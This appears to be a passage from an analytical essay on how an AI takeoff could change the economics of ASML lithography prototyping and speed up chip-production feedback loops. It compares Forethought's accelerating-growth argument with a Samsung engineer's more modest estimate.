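In an AI takeoff, compute might become far more valuable, and so might any machine that helps to produce it. In the earlier light source example, seven branches were worth building at €0.5 billion each, with a 20% chance of success per branch. If the takeoff raises the value of a working light source from €10 billion to €100 billion, the nth branch adds €20 billion × 0.8^(n−1) in expected value. This stays above €0.5 billion up to the 17th branch, so the best number of branches rises from 7 to 17, and the chance that at least one works rises from 79% to 98%.

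A larger prize can therefore add more branches than cheaper design does. If design was half the cost of a €1 billion branch, making it free would raise the best number of branches from 14 to 17 at the larger prize. Making the prize ten times larger adds ten branches at the lower cost. An observer who saw a company build 17 light sources during a takeoff might credit AI's abundant designs when the company was mostly responding to the price of compute.

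The increase is smaller if the designs may share a flaw. With the 50% chance of a fatal shared flaw from the earlier example, the best number of branches rises only from three to eight. Eight branches succeed 49% of the time, and more from the same family would add almost nothing. The company would do better to add eight branches from a second family with its own independent 50% chance of a flaw. These would cost €4 billion and raise the chance of success from 49% to 74%, a gain worth about €25 billion.

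But the cost of a prototype may also rise. If prototypes and production scanners need the same scarce optics, every set of mirrors used in a prototype means one fewer scanner to sell. According to Dolphin Research, ASML's supply chain, including Zeiss, had invested in enough capacity for about 90 low-NA scanners a year. That capacity would leave five sets of mirrors beyond those needed for the 85 scanners planned for 2027, and would fall short of the 110 scanners that ASML was considering for 2028. Building 17 complete prototypes in 2027 could use a fifth of that year's planned output.

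If the takeoff makes scanners ten times as valuable, a prototype that displaces one could therefore cost roughly ten times as much. With a €100 billion prize and a cost of €5 billion per branch, the best number of branches returns to 7, because the ratio of prize to cost is unchanged. If the cost only triples, to €1.5 billion, the best number is 12.

Testing a light source by itself avoids most of this problem, since the test doesn't need the scanner's full set of mirrors. So does testing a stage on its own rig, or a new resist that needs only an hour on a scanner. High stakes would therefore increase the number of module prototypes more than the number of whole-machine prototypes, just as cheap designs do.

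### Could these tools speed up a takeoff?

Forethought describes two feedback loops that involve chip hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the chip industry's research and then runs on the better chips. In the chip-production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories. More chips then lead to better AI and robots, which build more factories. Forethought estimates that integrating new technology into factories takes months, printing a stock of new chips takes many more months, and building a new factory takes years.

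The authors think both loops could make progress faster and faster. This requires each doubling of a loop's inputs to more than double its output. They put the chance of this at about 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone, setting aside obstacles such as regulation. For chip technology, they rely on historical data in which each doubling of hardware research effort led to about five doublings of compute per dollar.

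That effort included prototypes and experiments as well as thinking, and AI researchers directly increase only the thinking. Suppose thinking accounts for a share a of research inputs, so that doubling it alone has the same effect as a fraction a of a doubling of all inputs. Doubling the thinking would then give 5a doublings of compute per dollar, and the loop would accelerate if a were more than a fifth, which is not a demanding condition. This assumes that thinking can always substitute for experiments to some extent. If engineers had to wait for a scanner test however much thinking they did, more thinking would eventually add nothing. Forethought accepts that counting only the thinking lowers the historical figure, but still considers more than one doubling likely.

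The time lag of months is too short for ASML. In an appendix, Forethought notes that a factory can often start printing a new chip design without delay, whereas ASML's improved scanners must first be built and installed in factories. A reader suggested online that ASML's improvements would take longer than months because they often require new factories, and the authors agreed. The concession matters because the appendix counts ASML's research among the larger drivers of progress in chip technology. Forethought responds in the essay that the loops need not move at the pace of their slowest part, because AI would automate the faster parts first and the resulting progress would help it shorten the longer delays.

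The faster parts may well have room to speed up. *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* (Negele, 2025) examines the steps between tape-out and mass production for AI chips, and concludes that companies could probably shorten them further by spending more than is now economical. That extra spending could become worthwhile in a takeoff, just as a tenfold larger payoff would justify building more light sources. Because the paper considers only existing manufacturing technology, its finding is evidence that the chip design loop could speed up, but not evidence of how quickly ASML could introduce a new scanner.

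The Samsung engineer expects much less from AI. The engineer estimates that an AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth rate of chip production by only 20 to 30% over the next two to three years. For advanced chips, growth would go from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%. After three years, the higher figure would give about 11% more capacity than the baseline. Physical steps limit the gain, since suppliers need time to make precise parts, wafers take months to pass through a factory, and some faults appear only when a factory produces chips in volume. The engineer describes the estimate as ultimately a guess from personal experience.

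The post also gives ASML's output inconsistently, as about 65 EUV scanners a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is right. The mistake doesn't weaken the engineer's conclusion, since scanners are scarcer at 65 a year than at 65 a quarter.

A better objection is that 14% is probably too low a baseline for scanner capacity. If chipmakers have roughly 300 scanners, as in the invented example, adding 85 in a year would increase the total by 28% without help from future AI. Chip production may grow more slowly than that, because chipmakers are using EUV for more layers of each chip. Still, the engineer would change their mind if AI helped ASML raise output from about 65 scanners a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's plan for 110 in 2028 is well short of that, but it is about a 70% increase in two years, and ASML now wants to exceed that plan.

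Much of the disagreement arises because the two accounts consider different periods and kinds of AI. The engineer estimates what happens in two or three years, when chipmakers will mostly use machines that ASML has already designed. If the light source's timeline is a guide, even a successful prototype built today would barely affect production in that time. Forethought asks what happens once AI can automate the whole field, however long that takes, and includes a scenario in which these delays make growth slow at first but it later becomes extremely fast. Someone could therefore accept both the engineer's estimate for 2029 and Forethought's argument for 2040.

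They also disagree about how far AI can replace physical trials. The engineer argues that nobody can simulate how thousands of production steps interact, so factories must keep running real wafers to find faults. An AI that could predict the share of working chips without those runs would also change the engineer's mind. In terms of the screening model, the engineer expects simulator accuracy to stay low for a whole factory. Accuracy could still be high for a mirror or a stage, which would let ASML build fewer prototypes of those parts and finish them sooner.

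The two accounts differ most on robot labour. The engineer considers humanoid robots that replace technicians inside existing factories and expects little gain, because advanced factories already run almost automatically and companies can train new technicians fairly quickly. Forethought considers robots that build additional factories and the machines that go into them. If these robots can also build more robots, their number can keep doubling, and the shortage of scanners becomes temporary. The engineer's argument about technicians doesn't address this possibility, because it covers only the operation of factories. But Forethought's robots would have to polish mirrors and align scanners to extreme precision, and Forethought itself expects chip production to be the last of the loops that AI automates.

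Robots of that kind would also change the number of prototypes worth building in a way that cheap designs can't. If they cut the full cost of a light source branch from €0.5 billion to €0.05 billion while a working one was still worth €10 billion, the best number of branches would rise from 7 to 17, the same increase as with a prize ten times larger. The robots could also build enough test stands to run all 17 at once, but a light source that must run for six months to reveal contamination would still take six months to test.
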